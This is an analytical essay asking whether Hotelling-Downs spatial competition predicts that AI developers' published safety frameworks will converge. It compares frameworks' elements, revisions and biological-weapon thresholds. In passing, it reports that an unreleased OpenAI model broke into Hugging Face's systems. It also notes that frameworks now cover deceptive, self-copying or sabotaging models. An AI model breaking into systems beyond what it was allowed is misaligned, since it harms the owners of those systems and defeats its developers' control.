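# Does the median voter theorem predict that AI developers' safety commitments will converge?

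## Background: two-party competition and AI safety frameworks

The median voter theorem applies when a group settles a question by majority vote and the possible answers lie along one scale, as tax rates and speed limits do. The winning answer is then the one preferred by the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. In 1957 the American economist Anthony Downs used a closely related argument to explain why two parties competing for the same electorate tend to end up with similar programmes. Each party gains votes by moving toward the middle.

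AI companies also compete with one another. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Since 2023, a number of AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess their models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks. If Downs's argument applies to AI companies, competition should push these frameworks toward the same content. Whether it applies depends on the argument's assumptions and the details of the frameworks.

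### From two shops to two parties

The argument began with Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), which describes two shops selling the same product on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Customers bear the cost of getting the goods home, so at equal prices each buys from the nearer shop. If the first shop is a quarter of the way along the street, putting the second at the three-quarter mark would keep every customer within a quarter of the street's length of a shop. But the second owner does better by opening right beside the first, on the side with more street, and taking nearly three quarters of the customers. The first owner then has a reason to move too, and if both can keep moving, they end up side by side in the middle. Each sells to half the town, as they would have from the quarter marks, but people at the ends of the street travel twice as far.

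In Hotelling's model, distance can stand for any quality on which customers' tastes differ. Two cider merchants choosing how sour to make their cider face the same problem as two shopkeepers choosing a site. Hotelling thought the result was an "excessive sameness" in everything from shoes to Methodist and Presbyterian churches. He saw the same pattern in American politics, where each party tries to make its platform "as much like the other's as possible". The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had since moved almost to the Republican position. They were unlikely to lose the votes of convinced free-traders, who still found them the closer of the two parties.

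Hotelling's shops also set prices, and that part of the argument turned out to be wrong. d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed in 1979 that no stable pair of prices exists when the two sellers stand close together, so the model gives no ground for expecting them to gather at the centre. Parties charge no price, which leaves the political version standing. (AI developers do charge one.)

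Hindmoor points out in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* that Hotelling never mentioned a median. The Scottish-trained economist Duncan Black introduced it in 1948, in a paper about committee members voting on motions rather than about shops or parties. Black wanted to find "that motion which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority" (quoted in Vlek (2009), *Duncan Black*). Such a motion may not exist, but Black proved that one does when the members' preferences have a particular shape.

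In *Duncan Black*, Aldrich describes each member as having an ideal point, the position on the scale that the member likes best, and liking other positions less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked because a graph of them rises to a single peak and then falls. One of Black's examples of a suitable scale was the legal age for leaving school.

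For a more everyday example, suppose five people who share an office vote on the thermostat. Their ideal temperatures are 18, 19, 20, 23 and 25 degrees, so the median is 20. It beats 19 by three votes to two, because the people at 20, 23 and 25 prefer it. It also beats 21, the average of the five, by three votes to two, with the support of the people at 18, 19 and 20. No other temperature can beat it. But if enough of them hate a lukewarm room and would take either a cold one or a hot one over anything in between, their preferences have two peaks, and there may be no temperature that beats all the rest. Black's result also breaks down when the candidates in an election differ on two or more scales at once, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*.

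*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) treats a party as a team of people who want office for the income, prestige and power it brings, and who choose policies to win it. A government, on this view, is an entrepreneur "selling policies for votes instead of products for money". Hindmoor traces this half of the theory to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1942 had described democracy as a competitive struggle for votes but had not worked out what tactics it would require. Downs took the tactics from Hotelling's model of competition along a street.

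Downs turned Hotelling's street into a scale from 0 to 100, assumed that every voter has single-peaked preferences, and let voters be spread unevenly along the scale. If most voters are near the middle, a party at 25 and a party at 75 both move to 50. Each loses a few supporters at its own end, who abstain because they no longer see a difference between the parties, but gains more votes in the centre. If voters cluster at the two ends instead, moving to the centre would lose more votes to abstention than it gained, so the parties move apart. With several clusters and several parties, each party does best to stay at its own cluster and stress how it differs from its neighbours.

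The usual summary, "parties converge on the median", is much cruder than what Downs wrote, as Grofman (2004) argues in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*. The textbook version, which Hindmoor sets out, leaves out the threat that voters will abstain. In that version, everyone who votes picks the nearer party, so both parties move toward the median however voters' views are distributed.

Textbooks also tend to use the name "median voter theorem" for both Black's result and Downs's, which are different claims. Black showed that when positions lie on one scale and voters have single-peaked preferences, the median position beats every other in a two-way vote. This holds even if nobody is trying to win. The Hotelling-Downs claim is that two rivals who want the most support will both move to the median. It requires Black's conditions and several more, such as that the rivals care only about winning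 and that voters can see where they stand. Grofman lists more than a dozen assumptions in all. An electorate could meet Black's conditions while its two parties stayed at 25 and 75 on a 0-to-100 scale for decades because their leaders believed in those positions.

To forecast what AI companies will do, someone would need the claim that competitors converge. Applied to these companies, that claim may be called the Downs prediction: competition for the median chooser moves the rivals' published commitments to the same point.

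### What a safety framework contains

A published commitment is what a developer undertakes to do in its safety framework, which may differ from what it then does. The frameworks have different titles (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework), but their contents overlap a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) compares twelve of them and identifies nine recurring elements.

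| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on who can use the model and for what | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When a release has to wait | 9 |
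| Conditions for halting development | When work on the model itself has to stop | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the developer tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside the company and from outside | 12 |
| Revision | How the developer will update the framework | 12 |

The other parts of a framework depend on its capability thresholds. A developer picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes a level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. It tests its models before release, and often during training, to see whether they are approaching that level. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has committed to stronger safeguards, with tighter security to prevent theft of the model and restrictions to stop customers from using the dangerous ability.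 If the safeguards are not ready, the conditions for halting apply. METR found that the frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some also cover models that copy themselves onto other computers, models that deceive their developers, and large-scale manipulation of people.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, published in May 2025 and replaced in February 2026, includes a threshold called CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. It gives no figure for "significantly", so its own staff have to judge from test results whether a model has reached the threshold.

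Most developers define their thresholds qualitatively. Microsoft argues that this leaves flexibility while the understanding of the risks is still changing. xAI and Magic, a small company that builds coding models, rely much more on scores on specified tests. This does not necessarily make xAI's commitments stricter, because it describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". METR still counts xAI, like Anthropic, as having capability thresholds.

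The table therefore shows which subjects developers write about, but it is a poor guide to stringency, meaning how much keeping a commitment would burden the developer. Two companies can both write about halting development but set completely different conditions for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the same number of frameworks, found many commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict what a company will decide or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

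### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

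The Seoul commitments are voluntary. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that names the thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk "intolerable". Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, and these terms do not require different companies to choose the same ones.

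The deadline led more developers to publish frameworks. In August 2024, METR had three to compare. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve, adding those from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The list of twelve was unchanged in December 2025. The other eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not produced a framework of this kind. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had instead summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

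Publishing has since become less voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it, and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, criticized the new documents because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits, or a clear statement of who in the company decides.

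### Why the analogy is tempting

In one way, applying the argument to AI developers returns it to its original subject, since Hotelling was writing about firms, and Downs compared parties to oligopolists, the few large sellers in a concentrated market. The AI frontier is concentrated too. Twelve companies have frameworks, but fewer train the most capable models, and each of those can watch all the others.

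Developers' positions are also unusually easy to see. Anyone can download their safety frameworks, and METR and the Future of Life Institute compare them. These positions change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4, so a developer that wanted to move closer to a rival has had many chances to do so.

The same businesses also choose between the rival developers' models, the same legislators decide how far to trust the developers, and many of the same engineers consider their job offers.

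Hotelling's remark about the free-traders has a counterpart in AI safety frameworks. In a simple example, two developers start at 25 and 75, one with a strict framework and the other with a loose one, and customers' preferences fall at every point between. If the strict developer relaxes its framework a little, it wins some customers who had found its safeguards a nuisance and keeps the most cautious ones, because the other company is still looser. The loose developer can likewise gain customers by tightening a little, without losing those who care least about safety.

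## How the convergence result works and what it predicts here

In that example, each developer gains customers by moving toward the other. The proof of the Hotelling-Downs result shows exactly where the two would stop, and it requires little more than arithmetic with halfway points.

### The proof

In the model, every possible safety framework is a point on a line from 0 (loosest) to 1 (strictest). Each chooser, such as a customer, has an ideal point on the line and picks whichever of two developers is nearer to it. The developers are at x1 and x2, with x1 the looser. A chooser whose ideal point t lies between them is nearer to x1 when t − x1 < x2 − t, which rearranges to t < (x1 + x2)/2. So everyone below the midpoint between the developers picks the looser one, and everyone above it picks the stricter one.

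Let m be the median ideal point, and suppose the looser developer's position, x1, is below m. Its rival can win by choosing m. The dividing point is then (x1 + m)/2, which is below m, so the median chooser and everyone stricter pick the rival, and together they are a majority. Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Electoral Competition under Certainty* shows that the rival also wins at any other position closer to m than x1 is, on either side of m. If m is 0.4 and x1 is 0.2, the rival wins anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6.

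The last step is to find a pair of positions that neither developer would want to leave on its own, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If one developer is losing, it can copy the winner's position and tie. If the two are tied somewhere other than the median, either can move to m and win outright. Neither kind of pair is stable, which leaves only the pair with both developers at m. That pair is stable because a developer that leaves m while the other stays there loses.

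The model also predicts close contests, because a losing rival can always copy the winner. Grofman counts this among the model's unrealistic predictions for elections. For AI, it would mean two leading developers splitting the market almost evenly, which is strange to expect when customers also care about price and performance.

The halfway rule assumes that choosers dislike a framework that is too strict as much as one that is too loose by the same distance. A hospital might mind looseness far more. The median, m, still wins if preferences are single-peaked. Every chooser whose ideal point is at m or stricter prefers m to any looser position, because the looser position is further from their ideal in the same direction, and these choosers are a majority. m beats any stricter position for the same reason.

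### An example with five customers

Suppose five customers have ideal points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so the median is 0.4. Developer A starts at 0.2 and developer B at 0.8. Whichever developer is behind moves next.

| Latest move | A | B | Dividing point | A's customers | B's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| B moves | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2 | 3 |
| A moves | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 3 | 2 |
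| B moves | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.385 | 2 | 3 |
| A moves | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3 | 2 |
| B moves | 0.4 | 0.4 | none | tie | tie |

Until the final tie, four of the five customers never change supplier. Those at 0.1 and 0.3 stay with A, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 stay with B. Only the customer at 0.4 switches, and both developers rewrite their frameworks to win that one account. Most of the other customers end up worse off. The average distance from a customer to the nearer framework rises from 0.12 to 0.24. The customer at 0.9 starts with a supplier at 0.8 and ends with a choice between two at 0.4.

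The average of the five ideal points is 0.48, and a developer at 0.48 would lose to one at 0.4 by three customers to two. If the customer at 0.9 became stricter and moved to 1, the average would rise to 0.5 but the developers would not move. In this model, a customer with extreme demands has no more influence than one who is slightly stricter than the median.

The point of convergence changes if choices are probabilistic. In *The Dynamics of Locally Adaptive Parties*, Miller and Stadler studied parties that adjust their platforms in small steps and voters who choose probabilistically. The parties still converge, but on the mean of the voters' preferred positions, with more weight given to voters who care more. For five customers who cared equally, that mean would be 0.48.

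### What the model assumes

Unlike some of the model's other assumptions, the order in which rivals choose positions doesn't affect the result. According to Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, they end up at the median whether they choose at the same time, in a fixed order or whenever they like. This helps the analogy, since AI developers publish and revise their frameworks on different dates.

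Rivals also do not need to know exactly where the median is to converge. In Osborne's *Electoral competition* (2025), two candidates who share the same belief about its location both choose the point that they think the median is as likely to be above as below. If they thought it equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, both would choose 0.5. But when candidates have private information, their positions depend on it, so two developers relying on their own market research could take different positions.

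Entry undermines convergence much more. With both developers at 0.4, a third could enter at 0.5 and win the customers at 0.7 and 0.9, leaving the first two with one and a half customers each, on average. In a companion chapter of Osborne's *Electoral competition* (2025), politicians decide whether to run, and there is generally no stable outcome if citizens vote for the candidate they like best.

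The proof also counts only people who choose between developers, and many people whom AI systems could harm are not customers of the company responsible. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, makes this point about deceptive marketing and disinformation, whose harms usually fall on the public unless a court holds the company liable. If the two people at 0.7 and 0.9 were bystanders rather than customers, the median of the remaining three would be 0.3, and the developers would converge there. Surveying the bystanders would not change this result unless they could act on their wishes, for instance by voting for a legislator who regulates the developers.

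The theorem also assumes that a party offers everyone the same programme, which is so natural in politics that lists of assumptions tend to omit it. An AI developer may not have to do this. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) distinguishes providers that can commit to a different model for each user from those that must offer everyone the same one. A developer of the first kind could serve the customers at 0.1 and 0.9 without moving either offer toward the median. Its framework would still be a single document, but it would matter less to each customer than the terms they had been offered.

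The table sets out what each assumption does in the proof and what its nearest counterpart is among AI developers.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | A developer has to beat only one opponent | Twelve companies have frameworks, and several train models at the frontier |
| One scale | There is a single median, and "nearer" has a clear meaning | A developer can be strict about biological weapons and loose about cyberattacks |
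| Single-peaked preferences | A majority likes the median better than anything to one side of it | A customer might accept very strict safeguards or none, but dislike a mixture |
| Everyone chooses | Moving to the middle loses no support at the ends | Customers can refuse both developers, and many people at risk are not customers |
| Positions seen and believed | Choosers know who is nearer and expect the developer to keep its word | Frameworks are public, but the testing and security work behind them is mostly out of sight |
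| Rivals want only to win | No developer gives up customers for the sake of a position it believes in | Some developers say they exist to make AI safe |
| No entry | Nobody can take the customers at the ends | A new company can start at any position |
| One position for everyone | A developer cannot please both ends at once | Developers can offer different customers different models or terms |

Grofman thinks that breaking almost any of the standard assumptions tends to keep the parties some distance apart. Others think the result is more robust. Gehlbach, for example, shows that parties that care about policy still converge on the median if they can predict votes exactly. The disagreement is partly about how many assumptions fail at once, and for AI developers nearly every assumption in the table is at least doubtful.

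### Downs's exceptions

Downs's exception for voters clustered at the two ends can also apply to customers. Suppose 40 of 100 customers want a framework at 0.1, 20 want one at 0.5 and 40 want one at 0.9. Suppose also that nobody buys from a developer more than 0.15 from their ideal point. If the developers are at 0.1 and 0.9, each has 40 customers, and the 20 in the middle buy from neither. A developer that moved to 0.5 would gain those 20 but lose its own 40.

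The median customer in this example is at 0.5, and preferences are single-peaked. If everybody had to choose, a developer at 0.5 would beat one at either end by 60 to 40, so both developers would move there. They stay apart because customers can refuse both. Downs's voters abstain for a slightly different reason, because the parties have become too alike, but he treated this as equivalent to demand that falls with distance.

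This exception would apply to AI only if customers had strongly opposed views and could do without both developers. A security researcher who finds every commercial model too restricted might run a freely downloadable one instead, and a cautious bank might put off using AI. The exception does not apply if most customers are more flexible.

In Downs's other exception, several parties each stay at their own cluster of voters, because a party that moved would lose as many votes on one side as it gained on the other. Whether small parties survive depends partly on the voting rules. Where only the largest party wins, small ones tend to merge until two are left. A party with a tenth of the vote in every British constituency, for example, would probably have no seats. Under proportional representation, a party with a modest share of the vote can still win seats and join a coalition. The AI market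 is closer to proportional representation, because a developer with a tenth of the customers has a tenth of the sales.

Downs argued that even two parties cannot adopt identical ideologies, because they need enough difference between them to get people to the polls. If one ideology is very successful, other parties soon imitate it, and the parties then distinguish themselves in subtler ways. Two developers could likewise adopt matching rules for halting a release while advertising different research or testing methods.

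### When rivals drift toward the median

The theorem identifies an equilibrium, but not how rivals reach it or how long they take. The small steps in the five-customer example were one possible route, and a developer that knew all five ideal points could have moved straight to 0.4.

The route also depends on the developers' goal. In the example, they wanted only a majority. If B had wanted as many customers as possible, its best first move would have been from 0.8 to just above A, such as 0.25, which would have won it four customers out of five. The strict developer would have become almost as loose as the loose one. A could then have jumped just past B to 0.31 and won four customers, and they could have kept overtaking each other until they reached 0.4. Hindmoor describes this leapfrogging in his account of the theorem. Downs ruled it out because he thought voters would see a party that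 jumped past its neighbour as unreliable.

Gradual drift is more likely when rivals have to find better positions by trial and error. In *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections*, Kollman, Miller and Page (1992) used a computer to model parties that know voters' preferences only from polls and cannot work out the best platform. The parties behaved similarly under all three methods tested for finding a better one. The researchers concluded that convergence does not depend on parties being especially clever.

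Their follow-up, *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1993), simulates the search. In its main runs, 2,501 voters judge platforms on ten issues, with nine possible positions on each. The winner of an election keeps its platform for the next one. The loser, now the challenger, tests small changes on a random sample of 251 voters and runs on the best version it finds. By the fourth election, the winning platforms were among the most central 1 percent of all possible platforms. The two parties' platforms still stayed some distance apart and kept moving within the central region. Challengers won nearly every time at first but only about a quarter of the time by the tenth election, because small changes seldom beat an opponent that is already well placed.

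When voters cared most about the issues on which they held moderate views, the parties moved to the centre quickly and ended up near each other. The parties moved more slowly and stayed further apart when voters cared most about the issues on which they held extreme views. A party could get stuck with a platform that no small change would improve, even though a larger change would have made it much better.

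With only one issue, the simulated parties move to the median. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2005), in *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition*, report this from a rerun of the earlier model that Page described to them. In their own model, too, winners stand still and losers search. With one issue, a challenger with a new platform can win only by being closer to the median than the incumbent, so winning platforms never move away from the median and eventually reach it if losers keep experimenting. The losing party does not settle there, because even a party at the median can lose to a rival at the same spot, and it searches again after a loss.

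These models suggest that safety frameworks would drift only if developers changed them a little at a time and saw how customers reacted to each change. The developer that was behind would make most of the changes, and customers' preferences would have to stay the same for several rounds.

The frequent revisions of the frameworks fit this fairly well, but developers get much worse feedback than the simulated parties did. In Kollman and colleagues' simulations, parties could ask voters about a platform alone. A developer that loses a customer may not know whether its safeguards were too strict, its prices too high or its model too weak. Customers' preferences may also change whenever a new generation of models brings more useful and more dangerous capabilities.

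A developer without good feedback could copy whoever is doing best. *Replicating Electoral Success* (2024) models candidates who do this. It proves that two, three or four such candidates converge on the centre, though slowly with four, and that five or more do not converge.

### Three claims to test

The Downs prediction combines three claims about AI developers:

1. Their published commitments grow closer together.
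2. The commitments meet at the median chooser's ideal point.
3. Competition for that chooser is what brings them there.

The first can be true without the other two, and the first two can be true without the third. The theorem is mathematics, so no observation of AI companies could refute it. If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions does not hold for these companies.

The first claim is that developers' commitments move closer together. Someone could test this by comparing the stringency of a commitment that several developers make, such as the conditions for halting development, in each version of their frameworks. If the latest versions are as far apart as the first ones, that counts against the claim. Looser frameworks do not by themselves support it. Two developers whose stringency scores fell from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.1 and 0.5 would both have weakened their commitments without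 getting any closer.

The theorem does not specify how long convergence takes, so someone who believes it applies here could explain any remaining gap as convergence that is still under way. A fair test would require deciding in advance how many revisions of a safety framework should be enough. The simulations cannot provide that number, because nobody knows how many revisions correspond to one simulated election.

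Testing the second claim requires evidence about what choosers want that does not come from the frameworks. Otherwise one could call any point of convergence the median, and nothing could show the claim to be false. If both developers in the five-customer example settled at 0.1, four of the five customers would want something stricter, and the claim would be false. The Downs prediction also differs from a race to the bottom, in which rivals keep loosening their commitments whatever the median customer prefers. In Downs's model, a developer that went looser than the median would lose to one that stayed there.

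Observing how commitments respond to a change in the median would be a better test than a single survey. If most large customers began to demand stricter safeguards after a serious accident, commitments should tighten, and it would count against the claim if they didn't. Anyone running the test has to specify whose median they are using, since business customers, legislators and engineers may want quite different things. Miller and Stadler's model may also describe the market better, in which case developers would converge on the mean. Competition would still shape their commitments, but the second claim would be wrong as stated.

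The third claim is the hardest to test, because commitments could converge on the median without competition. For example, a legislature might find out what the median voter wants and require it of every developer. The claim would be less plausible if companies that share no customers became as similar as direct rivals, or if frameworks changed mainly when a law took effect and only in the parts the law covered.

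If competition drives changes to safety frameworks, a developer that loses customers because of its framework should be the next to revise it, and should move toward what those customers wanted. A developer that is gaining customers should mostly leave its framework alone. If both revise equally often, or if developers move away from the customers they have lost, something else is probably driving the changes.

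## Have published commitments become more alike?

Whether developers' commitments have moved closer together is the easiest part of the Downs prediction to check, but the answer depends on what one compares. Two leases may both have a repairs clause, but one may promise a plumber within a day and the other "reasonable efforts". Even if both promised a plumber within a day, keeping the promise would cost more in an old building than in a new one. Safety frameworks can likewise have the same parts but define them differently, and even frameworks that share definitions can differ in stringency.

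### Most frameworks have the same parts

In the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements*, METR compared only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that all three contained every element on its list. METR made the list by looking for what the three had in common, so this result is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. METR (2025) checked nine more frameworks against the same list in March.

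By METR's count in December 2025, all twelve frameworks included deployment safeguards, and seven included full elicitation, the least common of the nine elements.

| Developer | Elements, out of 9 | Missing elements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment, full elicitation |
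| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development, full elicitation, timing of evaluations |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds, security of model weights, conditions for halting development, full elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, full elicitation, timing of evaluations |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds, both sets of halting conditions, full elicitation, timing of evaluations |

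The number of companies whose frameworks had all nine elements doubled from three in August 2024 to six. The share of frameworks with every element fell from all to half because METR added nine frameworks, and it would have fallen even if no company had changed its existing one. The lower share therefore doesn't show that companies' commitments became less alike. A company that publishes its first framework with five of the elements lowers the average, but its commitments are closer to Anthropic's than when it had no framework.

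The companies with the largest gaps are not close rivals of OpenAI or Anthropic. Cohere sells AI to businesses, Naver runs a South Korean search engine, and NVIDIA mainly sells chips, many of them to other companies on the list. The Downs prediction is about competitors, so these gaps are only weak evidence against it. xAI's framework, which lacked three of the elements, is stronger evidence because xAI competes with OpenAI for many of the same users.

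The companies also agreed about the main dangers. Eleven of the twelve frameworks covered biological or chemical weapons, and eleven covered cyberattacks or malicious software. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon named AI that automates AI research as a risk. Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

These counts are now a year old. xAI's framework was a draft in March 2025 but was no longer labelled as one in December. METR's undated index of frameworks lists an update for xAI but none for Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, however, lists both Meta and xAI among the developers that published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Meta already had all nine elements, but xAI's total of six may now be too low. For Microsoft and Amazon, the December 2025 comparison is still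 the best guide.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind since 2023

Following the same companies over time removes the effect of newcomers. The first three developers to adopt frameworks have all revised them.

| Developer | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026), 3.3 (May 2026), 3.4 (July 2026) |
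| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025), 3.1 (April 2026) |

The companies revise their frameworks at very different rates. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows five versions in less than five months of 2026, while OpenAI has issued one new version of its framework in three years. This complicates any test of whether developers converge within a fixed number of revisions.

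The first versions had much the same design, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes limits on deployment and development that depended on a model's risk level. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

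Since then, the documents have become less alike in structure. The 2.x versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* first covered testing a model's abilities, then checking its safeguards, and then had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Version 3.4 consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and rules for regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk from a model is low, instead of defining a new AI Safety Level for each threshold. It thinks this leaves useful flexibility, but admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a strong argument.

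OpenAI kept its thresholds but reduced their number. Its 2023 framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and the 2025 version has only high and critical. The lower two levels may never have stopped a release, since OpenAI was willing to release medium-risk models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review of the new version, argues that they were still useful for comparing models.

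Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite change. In an April 2026 addition to its post on version 3.0, it introduced "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers these levels an improvement but calls version 3.1's new section on governance thin.

The three companies have moved closer in some other respects, including their treatment of models that might work against their own developers. Google DeepMind included deceptive models in February 2025, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, such as inside an AI company. OpenAI covers the subject in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how it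 meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI 2026). The document describes three levels of ability that could lead to a loss of control over a model, though OpenAI calls most of this exploratory.

The companies also now do more to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced reports on whether the company's safeguards are strong enough. An internal group reviews these reports before recommending whether to release a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026, which it publishes with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review.

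METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause, so its policy might no longer count as having both sets of halting conditions on the same checklist. In that case, the three companies that had all nine elements in 2024 would have become slightly less alike.

### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI's framework may soon change much more. In August 2026, the company found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

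OpenAI's own wording was milder. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, the company promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards in training and deployment, but gave no date.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold under the existing framework. The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include an update to its rules for how models should behave, but no new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers safeguards from training to deployment, as OpenAI wants the new framework to do, but OpenAI describes the post as an explanation of how it manages risk. The April 2025 version therefore appears to be still in force.

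OpenAI has already announced stricter rules outside its safety framework. Its August post requires automated monitoring whenever a model above a certain capability level uses tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored activity uses. A comparison of safety frameworks would miss this rule, even though it is public and requires substantial computing power.

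### Similar thresholds for biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best subject for comparing what the commitments mean, because nearly every framework covers them and several describe their thresholds in detail. The table shows each developer's threshold for concern about help for people without specialist expertise. The wording for Anthropic comes from version 3.4 of its policy, and the rest from METR's December 2025 comparison.

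| Developer | Who gets the help | What they could make | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain, and use, the weapon |
| OpenAI (High) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 |
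| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | People or groups with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact | Help that frontier AI would "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft (High) | People with medium skill, such as a science education | Known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | "Meaningful uplift" |
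| Magic | A non-expert | A virus or other agent that could cause a pandemic | Enough help to make it |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | A biological weapon | Detailed advice or automation, for example |

These thresholds are very similar. Most developers describe roughly the same person, someone with some scientific education but no experience with weapons, and Anthropic and OpenAI use almost the same wording. Google DeepMind refers to resources instead of training, so it would treat a rich amateur differently from a poor one.

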